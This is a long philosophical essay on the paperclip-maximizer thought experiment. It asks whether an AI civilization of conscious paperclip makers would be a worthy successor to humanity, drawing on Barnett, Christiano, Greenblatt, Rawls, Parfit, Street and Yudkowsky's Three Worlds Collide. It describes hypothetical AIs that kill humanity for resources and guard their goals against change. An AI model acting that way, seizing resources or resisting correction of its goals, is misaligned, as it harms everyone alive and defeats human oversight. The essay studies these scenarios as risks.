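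Now suppose we add a second term to the goal, worth 4 × 10^14 clips if humanity survives. Converting everyone into clips still gains 3 × 10^14 clips, but it now forfeits the 4 × 10^14 for human survival, so the machine leaves people alone.

It would still take the planet. If humanity cannot survive without the Earth, the second term is far too small to outweigh 6 × 10^27 clips. A term worth 10^28 would be large enough, but a few dozen people in a sealed tank might count as humanity surviving, and the machine could then use the rest of the Earth for clips. The second term therefore also has to describe something that people would want.

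A second goal would help only if it gave the machine a reason to leave people alone. Yudkowsky has pointed out that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred such things, would produce the same result as one that wanted only paperclips. Storytellers give it one goal because that is easier to explain. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "kindness" for a motive that would give a machine reason to spare people. In his sense, a powerful agent is kind if it devotes some share of its resources, however small, to helping existing weaker agents get what they want.

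### Danger and worth

This arithmetic shows that a powerful maximizer is dangerous if its goal leaves people out, whether or not the goal is silly. LessWrong gives the example of an AI whose goal is to eliminate cancer, which it could do by instantly vaporizing all humans. Another AI tries to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still open when the example was written, by converting all available matter into computers. Most people would be glad to see cancer eliminated and the hypothesis settled, but either AI would kill them, as a paperclip maximizer would.

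Whether a paperclip maximizer would be a worthy successor is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. Suppose it starts running in a galaxy with no life and no prospect of any, and fills the galaxy with paperclips. It has harmed nobody, yet most people would think the galaxy had been wasted. Now suppose alien colonists kill every human and then spend a billion years on Earth making music, falling in love and arguing about philosophy. They are as dangerous to us as the paperclip maximizer, but a cosmopolitan who called the killing an atrocity could still think the civilization they built was worth having.

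People often use the paperclip story to answer two different opponents. Some think a machine without malice will be harmless, and the story is a good reply to them because the machine would kill us just by turning the materials we need into paperclips. Others, like Sutton in his more provocative moments, accept that humans might die out and ask what would be so bad about that if intelligence continued. Telling them that the machine would kill us doesn't answer their question. The relevant question for them is whether they would be happy to leave behind a galaxy full of paperclips.

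### What else the story changes

The story makes that decision look easier than it is, because the machine also differs from a good successor in all five features listed earlier: consciousness, variety, killing, permanence and origin.

Bostrom doesn't say whether the machine is conscious, and when he mentions an artificial mind's inner life, he adds "if it has one". Yudkowsky seems to have had an unconscious machine in mind. In the same 2003 discussion, he gave AIXI-tl, a theoretical AI design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as an example of a hostile, "nonsentient" system. His later definition of a paperclip maximizer doesn't mention consciousness, but many listeners will still picture an unfeeling machine and conclude that nobody benefits from the paperclips. If the machine enjoyed every clip, a hedonist would have to count that enjoyment in its favour.

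The machine's product is also as repetitive as possible. The short story *The Last Paperclip* tries to make the best case for a different sort of paperclip AI. Its author does not want anyone to build one, but asks whether any superintelligence would count as aligned if we required only that a successor be "interesting". Readers who find such an AI acceptable may have objected to the original because it was boring, while those who still object must want something more than interest, such as the existence of someone who can be interested.

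Then there is the killing, which makes the paperclips look worse than they would in an empty galaxy.

The machine also rules permanently, because it protects its goal from change. Bostrom expects a friendly superintelligence to stay friendly for the same reason, just as a real friend wants to go on caring about you. He limits this argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal, and says humans may not have one. The machine would be much less alarming if it could lose interest after a thousand years, or if it had to obey its neighbours' laws on a single asteroid.

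Finally, the goal has almost no history. It comes from a programmer's mistake or from training that went wrong, or it is given no origin. In the 2004 message, Yudkowsky contrasts this with how humans come to share goals. A workable plan to turn Toronto into Lothlórien, the tree-city in Tolkien's novels, would have wide support because people share the genes that make them like flowers and trees. He also expected any intelligent species that evolved to develop ways of cooperating, even if its members grew up among strangers. So a paperclip maker from a species that evolved on a distant planet would probably have other motives too, some of which might be familiar.

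If we change all five features at once, we get a conscious species that makes many kinds of paperclips, lives peacefully with its neighbours, can change its mind, and inherited its love of paperclips from its ancestors. Few cosmopolitans would object to such a species, even though it still cares more about paperclips than anything else. So the paperclips themselves explain little of the horror. But the example doesn't show that each feature matters equally, or that any one of them would be enough to make a successor bad. Finding that out would take stories that change one feature at a time, such as one about paperclip makers that enjoy their work.

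### Why paperclips?

According to LessWrong, paperclips made a good example because nobody was likely to build a paperclip maximizer, and because paperclips seem harmless and stir no strong feelings, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The choice helps show that a goal can be lethal without sounding threatening, and it keeps listeners from arguing about whether the goal is worth the deaths.

Paperclips are a less fair choice for a story about worth. A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay about Clippy complained that they are "a sort of anti-art item", like tyres, bank statements or the DMV, the American office where people queue for driving licences. A machine that maximized music would strike us very differently from one that maximized paperwork. The commenter also thought the music maximizer would be more likely to exist, because novelty is part of being an agent. We often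 value things we don't understand or enjoy. Mozart might have hated modern electronic music but still recognized its maker as a fellow musician.

The comparison shows how much a low opinion of paperclips can affect people's judgment of the machine. But "a machine that maximizes music" suggests a composer, which nothing in the definition of a maximizer requires. If its goal is to maximize the number of pieces of music, as Clippy's is to maximize the number of paperclips, it will look for the shortest thing that qualifies as a piece and takes the fewest resources to make. It might fill the galaxy with copies of the same three notes, with nobody to hear them, which is hardly better than filling it with paperclips. A future in which the machine writes endless new symphonies for an audience that loves them sounds much better, but that version adds variety and conscious listeners as well as replacing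 paperclips with music.

The commenter makes a similar change in the other direction, supposing that each paperclip is unique and that the machines collect them to represent important moments in their lives. Paperclips then become interesting, perhaps even spiritual, but mainly because these machines have lives with important moments in them. Such a collector would also have little reason to destroy a planet for another trillion identical clips.

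The claim that agents naturally seek novelty is harder to assess. As with boredom in *Value is Fragile*, an agent that seeks novelty only as a means will stop when it no longer helps achieve the agent's goal. Arun nonetheless suspects that "a world committed to making paperclips would be surprisingly rich". This has some merit, since a machine trying to turn galaxies into paperclips would first need to do a great deal of physics, engineering and exploration. An outsider might find that period fascinating, and it could last for millions of years. But the machine would value its discoveries only for the clips they led to. Each clip also counts for every second it exists, so the machine has a reason to finish the interesting part quickly.

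### Is such a machine incoherent?

Another kind of critic thinks the machine could not exist. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues that stories of this type describe minds that are "logically incoherent". The paper doesn't discuss paperclips directly, and its main examples are about happiness. In one, programmers tell a superintelligence to make humans happy, and it forces everyone onto a dopamine drip. In another, which comes from Yudkowsky, an AI learns to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling faces and fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

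Loosemore asks how a machine could be clever enough to overpower humanity but not clever enough to see that the drip isn't what anyone meant by happiness. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong, that its programmers can make mistakes, and that they were telling it the drip was one of those mistakes. To carry on anyway, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Such a machine would contradict itself, because it would know it was fallible but act as if it weren't. Loosemore argues that if it ignored evidence this stubbornly about happiness, it would presumably do so about everything else, and would never become intelligent enough to threaten anyone.

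He repeated the argument on LessWrong in 2015, and commenters there gave what has become the standard reply. Suppose the programmers want benevolence but write a rule, which one commenter calls B001, that captures it badly. Like Biko's AI, the machine may fully understand what its makers would have preferred, but if its goal is to maximize B001, it has no reason to switch to benevolence.

Another commenter pointed out that Loosemore treats certainty about facts and certainty about values as the same thing. An AI can doubt every factual conclusion it reaches and still never doubt that more paperclips are better. If it has false beliefs about metallurgy, it will make bad steel, which will give it a reason to correct those beliefs. If it has a goal that its makers regret, its plans will still work, so it will have no such reason to change the goal.

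This reply answers the charge of incoherence, but Loosemore has a better point about design. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* proposes that the machine should have to check its plans with people before acting, and drop any forceful plan if people object. Yudkowsky had worried that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they were always satisfied. Loosemore asks why it would do that before checking whether they minded. The question is fair, because a rule that people must agree first is different from a score that goes up when they are pleased. A machine that followed such a rule would be much safer, but it would not be the paperclip maximizer, and its builders would have to succeed in giving it the rule. In the squiggle version, the builders fail to give the machine the motives they intended.

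Loosemore also doubts that real intelligence will have a single explicit goal. He contrasts logical machines of that kind, none of which had reached human-level intelligence, with the roughly seven billion humans, whose minds balance large numbers of weak constraints. Humans show that general intelligence can work without a single goal, but their example doesn't rule out a general intelligence that has one.

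AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* supports a more modest version of his doubt. No physical system can do enough computation to maximize anything perfectly, so every real goal-seeking system is at best a "pseudo-agent". These range from a thermostat to a system that builds a mining empire to pay for keeping a room at 68 degrees. Yudkowsky's definition allows for limited computing power, since his machine need only compare the actions it has identified, but it must always judge them all by the same standard. A real system might pursue paperclips very effectively inside the factory and never apply that standard to the people outside, in which case the arithmetic about human bodies would not apply to it.

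## Conscious paperclip makers and the man who counts grass

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett offered a version of the paperclip story in which a civilization of conscious paperclip makers feel satisfaction as they make more paperclips. Their goal is as pointless as in the original story, but one common reason for calling the outcome worthless, that nobody is there to benefit from it, no longer applies.

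Barnett compared the makers to someone who wants a luxury watch. A cheap watch tells the time just as well, and the wish for an expensive one did not seem to him much worthier in itself than an AI's wish for a paperclip. Yet most people think it is a small good when somebody saves up for a luxury watch and gets it. That good comes from the buyer rather than the watch, and Barnett thought the same could be true of a paperclip and its maker.

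Barnett's argument was about total utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible, added up over everyone who will ever live. Hedonistic utilitarians count pleasure and suffering, so for them a maker's pleasure in a clip matters as much as an equally intense human pleasure. Preference utilitarians count how far beings get what they want, which gives them an even simpler reason to value the clips. Barnett suggested that on their view it should hardly matter whether the makers are conscious. On either view, he argued, we shouldn't conclude that an AI civilization would be worth almost nothing just because its goals are arbitrary.

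Barnett was not recommending that people step aside. He thinks human extinction would be bad, mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, and he supports work on giving AIs human preferences. He also expects AIs that learn from human data to want things less peculiar than paperclips.

It is not clear, though, what Barnett's makers want. He wrote that AIs, like animals, might pursue their goals because doing so feels good. If that is literally their reason, they want the feeling, and the clips are a means to it. A maker clever enough to rewrite its own mind could have the feeling without the clips, and would probably stop making them. If the makers want clips for their own sake, their bodies contain material that could become clips, and their enjoyment uses energy. They would have a reason to replace themselves with unconscious machinery as soon as it could do the work with less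 material and energy, much as the AI in the commenter's sequel to the Pebblesorter story turned the sorters into heaps.

So the civilization lasts only if its members want to keep enjoying their work as well as to make clips, or if consciousness is part of the most efficient way to make them. On the second possibility, Barnett notes that many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was an extremely primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different animals, Barnett argues, it may come naturally with any sophisticated mind. But a paperclip civilization could redesign itself from scratch, which evolution could not do with those animals.

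### Polls and surveys

Barnett suspected that many people in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with limited resources, dismiss AI civilizations because they picture a paperclip maximizer. His evidence was a Twitter poll, which is weak support because it only counted people who saw his posts and chose to respond. Even a perfect sample wouldn't show that picturing a paperclip maximizer causes the dismissal, since someone who already thinks AI civilizations are worthless may use paperclips as an illustration.

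Scattered comments suggest that opinions vary. One participant in a related discussion thought a universe of paperclips could be good as long as the AI was "having a good time". Another, responding to an essay by Paul Christiano, set no such condition. This commenter would rather not become paperclips, but thought the paperclips would at least be a permanent mark of human civilization, and doubted that our distant descendants' values would seem much less ridiculous. Christiano answered that he had met this view a few times among futurists but that it seemed rare.

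No controlled survey seems to have tested these impressions. A useful one would describe successors who are equally conscious and happy and who arrive without killing anyone, varying only what they want. Half the respondents might read about successors who want paperclips, and half about successors who want music. The closest existing surveys are about how people should treat conscious AIs.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked 765 members of the public whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. About 43% agreed for AI with subjective experience, compared with 22% for AI without it. Consciousness evidently matters to many people, as Barnett would expect. But 32% disagreed with protecting conscious AI, and support for protecting business corporations was slightly higher, at 49%.

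*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports responses from 2023 on what people should do if a large language model, an AI that learns from huge amounts of text, develops the capacity to suffer. Of the respondents, 67.9% agreed that we must not cause it unnecessary suffering, and 50.4% that we must respect its personhood. In the same year's survey, 47.9% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. These figures don't show whether people would mind extinction less if AI successors were happy, or whether they would care what the successors were happy about.

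### Deserving care and deserving control

A person can want to protect a conscious AI without agreeing to let it run anything. In 2018, in the essay that drew the comment about permanent marks, Christiano distinguished between an AI being a moral patient, for instance because it can suffer, and an AI having preferences whose satisfaction we would regard as morally good. He thought the two properties were different, though they could be related in complicated ways, and that the second mattered more for the long-run future.

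How we should treat a being and whether we should want it to succeed are separate questions. A torturer can feel pain, so a doctor should treat his injuries, but nobody should help him get what he wants. We could not harm an unconscious machine that wanted to fill the galaxy with flourishing lives, but we might be delighted if it succeeded. Barnett's paperclip makers resemble the torturer only in that their ability to enjoy things determines how we should treat them, but not whether we should want more of what they make.

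Christiano feared that compassionate people would slide from caring about an AI's welfare to being happy with whatever it chose to do. He expected the problem to get worse because companies could design systems to arouse sympathy. Anyone who pointed out that such a system had dreary goals might look like a monster.

Christiano also thought that people who trust our "AI descendants" are comparing them to children. They imagine machines spreading through the universe and making some strange equivalent of art. He found it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing some equivalent of profit. A corporation makes money by selling people things they want. An automated one might keep increasing a number that once measured sales after its customers were gone, just as the paperclip maximizer keeps making clips when there is no paper to hold together.

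Neither comparison is accurate, as Christiano himself said. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on his essay that a human author wrote partly with GPT-4, explains some of the differences. Children grow up with human biology and a good deal of human experience, which gives them some empathy with their parents, and nobody can copy a child a million times. Corporations operate under laws and have no experiences of their own. People who picture an automated PepsiCo will probably picture something that feels nothing, so the comparison makes the successor look bad partly by leaving out the consciousness that Barnett gave his paperclip makers. A fairer comparison would use a conscious PepsiCo that was thrilled by every quarterly report.

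Christiano's standard for a good successor is demanding. He would call an AI a good successor if he preferred giving it control of the world to accepting a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what people want, and a 10% chance of extinction. If V stands for the value of each outcome, the successor qualifies when:

V(successor) > 0.9 × V(aligned AI) + 0.1 × V(extinction)

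If extinction is worth zero, the successor's civilization has to be worth more than nine-tenths as much as the future people would build with an aligned AI. So someone could believe that every happy paperclip maker has a life well worth living and still think their civilization falls far short of that threshold.

He thought some unaligned AIs might be good successors, such as a civilization that had evolved in a simulation under conditions like ours. He felt strongly that we should treat aliens as we would want them to treat us. He guessed that the value of AIs flourishing on their own terms would make up for about 25% of what we would lose by building unaligned AI, though he said more thought could move that figure down to 0% or above 90%. He recommended waiting even with a promising candidate, because people with an aligned AI could still hand over control later but could not take it back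 once they had.

### Enjoyment as a by-product

The most damaging reply to Barnett came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in the comments on Barnett's post. Greenblatt was willing to argue on utilitarian terms. He expected nearly all the value in a large future to come from beings deliberately trying to create it, and very little to come as a side effect of other activities.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ordinary clip-making produces one unit of happiness per unit of computing power, while minds designed for happiness produce 1,000. If the makers use all their computing power for clips, they average one unit of happiness per unit of computing power, while a civilization that uses 1% on minds designed for happiness and wastes the rest averages ten. Greenblatt thought that even two civilizations trying to create good experiences could easily differ by a factor of 100,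 because they might disagree about which experiences were best.

Barnett answered that an AI that selfishly gives itself intense happiness adds as much value as one that gives the same happiness to somebody else. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, so far fewer would exist to be happy. This objection is especially serious for the paperclip makers, who want more clips but don't particularly want more makers. Christiano had made a similar point to a commenter in 2018. Even if the objects an AI wants turn out to be conscious and have good experiences, he said, we probably shouldn't expect much value from them, because nobody is trying to produce it.

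Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a simpler argument with a toy model. He supposed that there are a million possible sets of values, of which humanity holds 1,000, including his own. An aligned AI that weighted all human values equally would give Shah's values 1/1,000 of the total weight. An unaligned AI with values drawn at random from the million would give them 1/1,000,000 on average. Shah meant the model to apply to any values, including utilitarian ones.

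Barnett asked whether Shah felt the same about the next generation of humans, who will also have their own values. Shah said he would certainly object if they came to glorify war and slavery, but that he expected their values to be closer to his than an unaligned AI's, because they would share much more of his background.

These replies depend on how humans would use the future. Barnett is pessimistic, pointing out that few humans are utilitarians and that most people spend their money mainly on themselves and their families. If that continued, a utilitarian might see little difference in value between people buying watches and machines making paperclips. Greenblatt expects that people who want to do good with vast amounts of computing power will be able to buy it cheaply from those who would rather own a nice piece of land on Earth. Nobody knows which of them is right, but a utilitarian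 who is unsure has some reason to prefer the future in which somebody might be trying to do good.

### Mud, grass, radios and Tuesdays

Barnett's watch buyer presumably wants other things too. Philosophers have invented people with much stranger desires, usually to test whether wanting something is enough to make it good.

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggests telling someone that you want a saucer of mud. They will probably ask what for. If you reply that you don't want it for anything and just want it, a listener who took you seriously would keep asking, perhaps about whether the mud was a symbol of something or whether you found it delightful. Anscombe thought that without some such answer we cannot make sense of the claim that you want it. In her view, wanting requires that "a man should see what he wants under the aspect of some good" (quoted in *On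 Desiring the Desirable*, 2009). He can be wrong about whether the mud has the good feature, but the feature he has in mind must really be a form of good.

Barnett's makers pass Anscombe's test, because once they say "I enjoy it", there is no need to ask further why they make paperclips. The original paperclip maximizer may not pass. It tries to get paperclips, and Anscombe regarded trying to get something as the basic sign of wanting it, but the maximizer need not see anything good in them. If she is right, we may not fully understand what it means to say that it wants them. This would not make the machine any less dangerous, but it would weaken the preference utilitarian's case for adding its satisfied wants to the total. Passing the test doesn't show that a want is good, however, since a man who enjoys cruelty also passes.

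In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks what is good for a person with an odd desire. He imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns, and who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls defines a person's good as successfully carrying out a rational plan of life, and he accepts that this definition "forces us to admit" that counting grass is good for this man.

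Rawls expects us to try other explanations first, such as that the man developed a fear of people early in life and counts grass to avoid them. A rational plan for him should centre on grass only if his nature is to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him. The same suspicion probably affects how people react to conscious paperclip makers. If a friend stopped seeing anyone and made paperclips all day, we would know something was wrong, and it is hard to put that knowledge aside when thinking about aliens who were never lonely.

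The grass counter is an exception to what Rawls calls the Aristotelian Principle, the idea that people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. People can also make almost any activity more complex, as when a prisoner invents elaborate ways of doing daily chores. If the paperclip makers were like us in this respect, they would soon develop different styles of clip and argue about them. But Rawls presents the principle as a psychological fact about humans, probably explained by natural selection, and gives no reason to expect it in every possible mind.

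Rawls also limits what follows from the case in two ways. First, people single out things like knowledge and beauty for praise because they tend to benefit others as well as those who have them, and counting grass benefits nobody else. Second, principles of justice restrict every rational plan, so the grass counter may not demolish his neighbours' houses to make more lawn. Rawls's view therefore supports only part of a defence of the paperclip makers. It allows that clips could be good for them, but it gives them no right to take anyone's planet.

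In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), the American philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a case without enjoyment, in which a strange state makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn cannot see how this state gives him even a weak reason to turn on radios, because he thinks it lacks any thought that there is something good about a radio's being on.

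Quinn's man resembles the original paperclip maximizer, and Rawls's man resembles Barnett's makers. If Quinn's man enjoyed switching on radios, he would seem to have a reason to do it, but the reason would be the enjoyment. People who think desires give us reasons can object that Quinn has described a tic, since real desires involve more than a tendency to act. People also daydream about what they want and feel disappointed when they don't get it. This objection is fair, but it makes desires matter because of the feelings they involve, which an unconscious machine would not have.

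Some philosophers would disagree. The essay *In which I curate and relate great takes from 80k* describes views on which an entity can merit moral consideration without being conscious, if it has the right kind of agency, with preferences, goals and interests. People who hold such a view need to explain why the maximizer has interests but the urge to turn on radios does not create any. They might point out that the maximizer plans decades ahead and weighs options, but these abilities make it better at getting clips, and it is hard to see why skill at pursuing a goal should make achieving it more valuable.

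In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, knowing exactly how much it will hurt. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone. He has no false beliefs about time or about who will suffer. Parfit still thinks the preference is irrational, because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

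If Parfit is right, even a well-informed person can have mistaken preferences. Satisfying them need not do any good, and in this case it leaves the man worse off. An AI could have such preferences about its own future, or about that of billions of copies of itself. A preference utilitarian who gave it whatever it asked for might cause a great deal of pain.

Sharon Street takes the other side in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She defends what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, whose strange values would survive complete information and perfect consistency. Any real person who claimed not to care about future Tuesdays would almost certainly have other desires that conflicted with that indifference, so we would suspect a mistake by that person's own standards. Parfit's man has such a conflict every week. A coherent eccentric would have to be very unlike a human being,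 and Street argues that once we imagine one in detail, it is no longer obvious that the eccentric is mistaken.

Street thinks that reasons come from each agent's own values. On her view, if the paperclip makers are coherent, they have every reason to make paperclips, and nobody can show them that they are confused. People who value music or their grandchildren have equally good reasons to stop the makers from taking over, and are not confused either. Quinn and Parfit deny that a bare desire gives anyone a reason, while Street thinks it can give one to whoever has it. On all three views, a maker's wish for a paperclip does not by itself give the rest of us a reason to want the paperclip to exist.

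### Are the happy makers living well?

Barnett's conclusion therefore needs the further premise that satisfied makers have wellbeing and that wellbeing makes the world better wherever it occurs. Whether they have it depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers still use Parfit's classification of the main answers, from an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. Desire-satisfaction theorists think it goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, make a life better whether or not the person wants them.

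Here is roughly what a simple version of each theory would imply about four groups of makers, all of whom want nothing except clips.

| The makers | Hedonist | Desire-satisfaction theorist | Objective-list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| They enjoy every clip and do nothing else | Excellent lives | Excellent lives | Pleasant but poor lives |
| They get their clips and feel nothing | No wellbeing | Excellent lives, if desires without feelings count | Little or no wellbeing |
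| They enjoy clips that don't exist, because a machine deceives them | Excellent lives | Bad lives | Worse lives than the first group |
| They enjoy each clip a little less, but they also love their friends and study the stars | Good lives, depending on how much they enjoy the rest | Excellent lives, but only because of the clips | Much better lives than the first group |

Hedonists are the makers' strongest supporters, but they care only about the pleasure. They would value the deceived makers just as much, and would give up the clips if the same energy could produce more pleasure another way. They also need to know how the makers feel while they work. A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that AIs might spend much more time producing than consuming, and that fear and stress could be useful even to very clever minds. A civilization that felt a moment's delight at each finished clip and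 dread the rest of the time would be a disaster by hedonist standards.

Desire-satisfaction theorists value the clips more directly, which leads to some odd results. Parfit describes meeting a stranger with a disease that is probably fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. If getting what you want always improves your life, this cure improves Parfit's, which he finds implausible. Most of the clips in a galaxy would be like that cure, because a maker on one planet wants clips on all the others but will never see or hear about them. A theorist who counts only desires about one's own life could ignore these distant clips, but would then be ignoring nearly everything the makers care about.

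Creating a desire and then satisfying it may not make anything better. Parfit imagines someone who offers to improve your life by making you addicted to a drug. Every morning you will have an extremely strong desire for an injection, which is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, and you will always have a supply. You would satisfy thousands of strong desires, but few people would accept the offer. In the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993), the philosopher Peter Singer considered treating a new desire as a debt that its satisfaction cancels. Someone who holds this view can agree that existing makers should have some clips and still see no gain in creating a trillion more makers who want them. Barnett's argument about preferences requires instead that each new satisfied desire adds something to the world.

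The objective-list theorist comes closest to explaining why many people would find the makers' civilization sad even after hearing how happy they are. The makers have pleasure, which is on most lists, and lack nearly everything else on them. However, if achievement is on the list, makers who learn to take apart stars for their iron may be doing rather well. And if the makers come to value one another, as the fourth group does, they begin to resemble the people in Rawls's book, who take pleasure in each other's skill.

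It is harder to say where the list comes from. A Pebblesorter philosopher listing the things that improve any life would presumably begin with correct heaps, and would pity humans for having none. Objective-list theorists can reply that knowledge and friendship have a better claim to be on the list, since people in very different societies value them. But those people all belong to one species, so their agreement is weak evidence about what would be good for a mind with no use for friends.

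## The Babyeaters and the Superhappies: aliens who can suffer and bargain

Six months after the Pebblesorter story, Yudkowsky published *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella about two alien species that are conscious, cooperative and loving, but whose behaviour horrifies the humans who meet them. He writes in the introduction that he wanted to illustrate some points about "naturalistic metaethics", an account of right and wrong that relies on nothing supernatural. Both species have a history that explains their values, and both can defend those values in argument.

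### A species that eats its children

A human research ship from the colony of Huygens visits a star that has just flared up and finds an alien ship there for the same reason. The aliens send a huge archive, which shows crystalline creatures chasing and swallowing their own young, who protest. A parent may have a hundred children, of whom about one survives. The children can think and talk, so "babies" is a mistranslation, but the crew still call the aliens Babyeaters.

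*The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the first of the novella's eight parts, explains how the Babyeaters came to eat their children. Their ancestors had hundreds of offspring at a time, as many fish do. They took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and each tribe kept its young together in pens. No tribe could feed them all. The survivors did better if the adults ate some of the young, but any parent could gain by secretly sparing its own. Tribes therefore punished merciful parents as traitors. The Babyeaters later developed honour, friendship and loyalty from the emotions tied to this practice, and their word for "good" literally means "to eat children".

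The Babyeaters have literature and science. They have had no wars since they adopted the scientific method, although in their last war the science-users killed everyone else. They love their children and consider it heroic to overcome that love. They have the technology to have only one child each, but choose not to.

The Babyeaters try to convert the humans. They argue that eating most of a large brood makes a species evolve faster, and that this should convince anyone because every species needs to survive. The ship's pilot asks whether they have ever tried having thousands of children instead of hundreds, which would speed up evolution further. They could easily do it but never have. They had also been eating their young for millions of years before they heard of evolution, so the argument can't be their real reason.

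The Babyeaters are conscious and live varied lives, so none of the standard complaints about paperclips applies to them. The crew is horrified by how their children die. The ship's engineer works out that a swallowed child's brain takes about a month to break down, probably in a lot of pain. The pilot says that each year the Babyeaters kill ten times as many children as they have adults. If both are right, then at any moment about five children are dying for every six adults alive. Someone who judged the civilization by its total happiness would have to weigh that suffering against the good things in Babyeater life, such as poetry.

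One crew member starts to say that humans can't impose their standards on another species, and wonders whether the children want to die. The children don't want to die, and they run from their parents because they haven't yet developed the adult emotions that make the practice seem holy. Respecting the aliens' values therefore means respecting the values of the one child in a hundred who survives to adulthood.

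The science-fiction writer Peter Watts recommended the story in his blog post *In Praise of Baby-Eating*. One commenter felt nothing for the children, and argued that humans couldn't know what pain meant to a crystal and would be fools to rearrange a civilization based on a translation. That would be a good reason for caution in real life, but the archive in the story leaves little doubt that the children suffer. Another commenter thought that the point of view of the 99% of children who die matters at least as much as that of the adults.

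### The Superhappies' offer

A third ship then arrives, carrying the Superhappies, a much more powerful species. They seem to use a single biological system for both genes and thoughts, so they share thoughts and feelings when they have sex. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and heartbreak among themselves, and they don't lie. When their crew learned about the Babyeaters, nearly all of them were too distressed to keep working.

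*Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved* points out that the Superhappies see our tolerance of pain much as we see the eating of babies. Akon, the human commander, protests that people have chosen to live with pain. The Superhappies' spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd, answers that human children haven't. A hurt child only calls for the pain to stop, without thinking about what it means. The humans had made almost the same argument on behalf of the Babyeater children a few hours earlier.

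She proposes that all three species change until each can accept the others.

| Species | What it would change | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Children would become self-aware only after the age at which parents eat them. Nobody would feel bodily pain, embarrassment or romantic misery. | Two more species that eat their young |
| Humans | They would lose the same kinds of suffering. They would also have many extra infants and eat most of them before they became sentient. | Superhappy art and humour, and the Superhappies' form of love |
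| Superhappies | They would eat infants too, learn to make art and jokes, and come to want more complex pleasures. | An end to the suffering they share with their neighbours |

This is more generous than anything the humans had planned. Their best idea was to alter the Babyeaters' children, sterilize the adults, and imprison or kill any who resisted. Akon admits that nobody on his ship had thought about compensation.

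But the offer isn't much of a bargain, because the Superhappies will impose the terms anyway. When the Babyeaters refuse, the Superhappies destroy the Babyeaters' ship and prepare to change the whole species by force. Readers commenting on *Three Worlds Decide*, the part that contains the offer, noticed how little the weaker species would gain. One wrote that alien art and jokes are worth almost nothing to people who must give up their identity to get them. Another asked why whole species should make this decision instead of individuals.

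A third reader suggested switching pain off by default while letting people turn it back on. This seems to me the best counter-offer in the comments, because it answers the Lady 3rd's point about children and still leaves adults a choice. She might have refused, since she says human choice matters less to her species than to ours. But the Superhappies don't have to change humans to end their own distress. She says that if they met a species they couldn't repair, they would edit their own empathy so that its pain no longer hurt them, and keep only the urge to relieve it.

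The offer also works as one of Dennett's knobs. The altered Babyeater children could still run, scream and make simple objections, but they would not be conscious and could not suffer. Readers who stop being horrified at this change were reacting to the suffering. At least one reader thought that eating creatures that had never been conscious didn't sound so bad. The ship's pilot refuses outright because he thinks the Superhappies want to turn people into "something inhuman", and no reduction in suffering would answer that objection.

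### Two endings

The crew discover that their ship's drive can make a star explode, which would cut the only known routes through that star's system. Destroying the star where the three ships met would kill the crew but keep the Superhappies away from humanity. It would also keep the Superhappies away from the Babyeaters, who would go on eating their children indefinitely.

In the "Normal Ending", Akon accepts the offer and the ship goes home. A quarter of the crew kill themselves when they learn the terms. On Earth, many parents kill their children and then themselves, though Akon reflects that the children would not have been as afraid of a world without pain as their parents were. The Superhappies arrive in crystal ships, having already changed their own tastes as promised. Akon pinches himself to feel pain one last time, cries, and lives "happily ever after".

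In the "True Ending", the officer responsible for the crew's sanity stuns Akon and takes command. The ship returns to Huygens and blows up that star instead, which closes the route to Earth but leaves the Superhappies free to rescue the Babyeater children. The colony gets less than four hours' warning, and fifteen billion people die.

Readers suggested less destructive options. One proposed waiting a week for the Superhappy fleet to pass into Babyeater space, then destroying the star where the ships had met. Another, who remarked that they already buy ice cream instead of saving starving children, would have destroyed that star immediately.

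### The readers who chose the Superhappies

Yudkowsky let his readers decide which ending was "true". The surrender would stand unless somebody proposed the alternative in the comments before he posted the first ending, and somebody did. He seems to have thought the surrender was the worse outcome. In a comment he described the Superhappies as being as nice as aliens can get while remaining "irrevocably opposed to human values", and observed that some readers agreed with them anyway.

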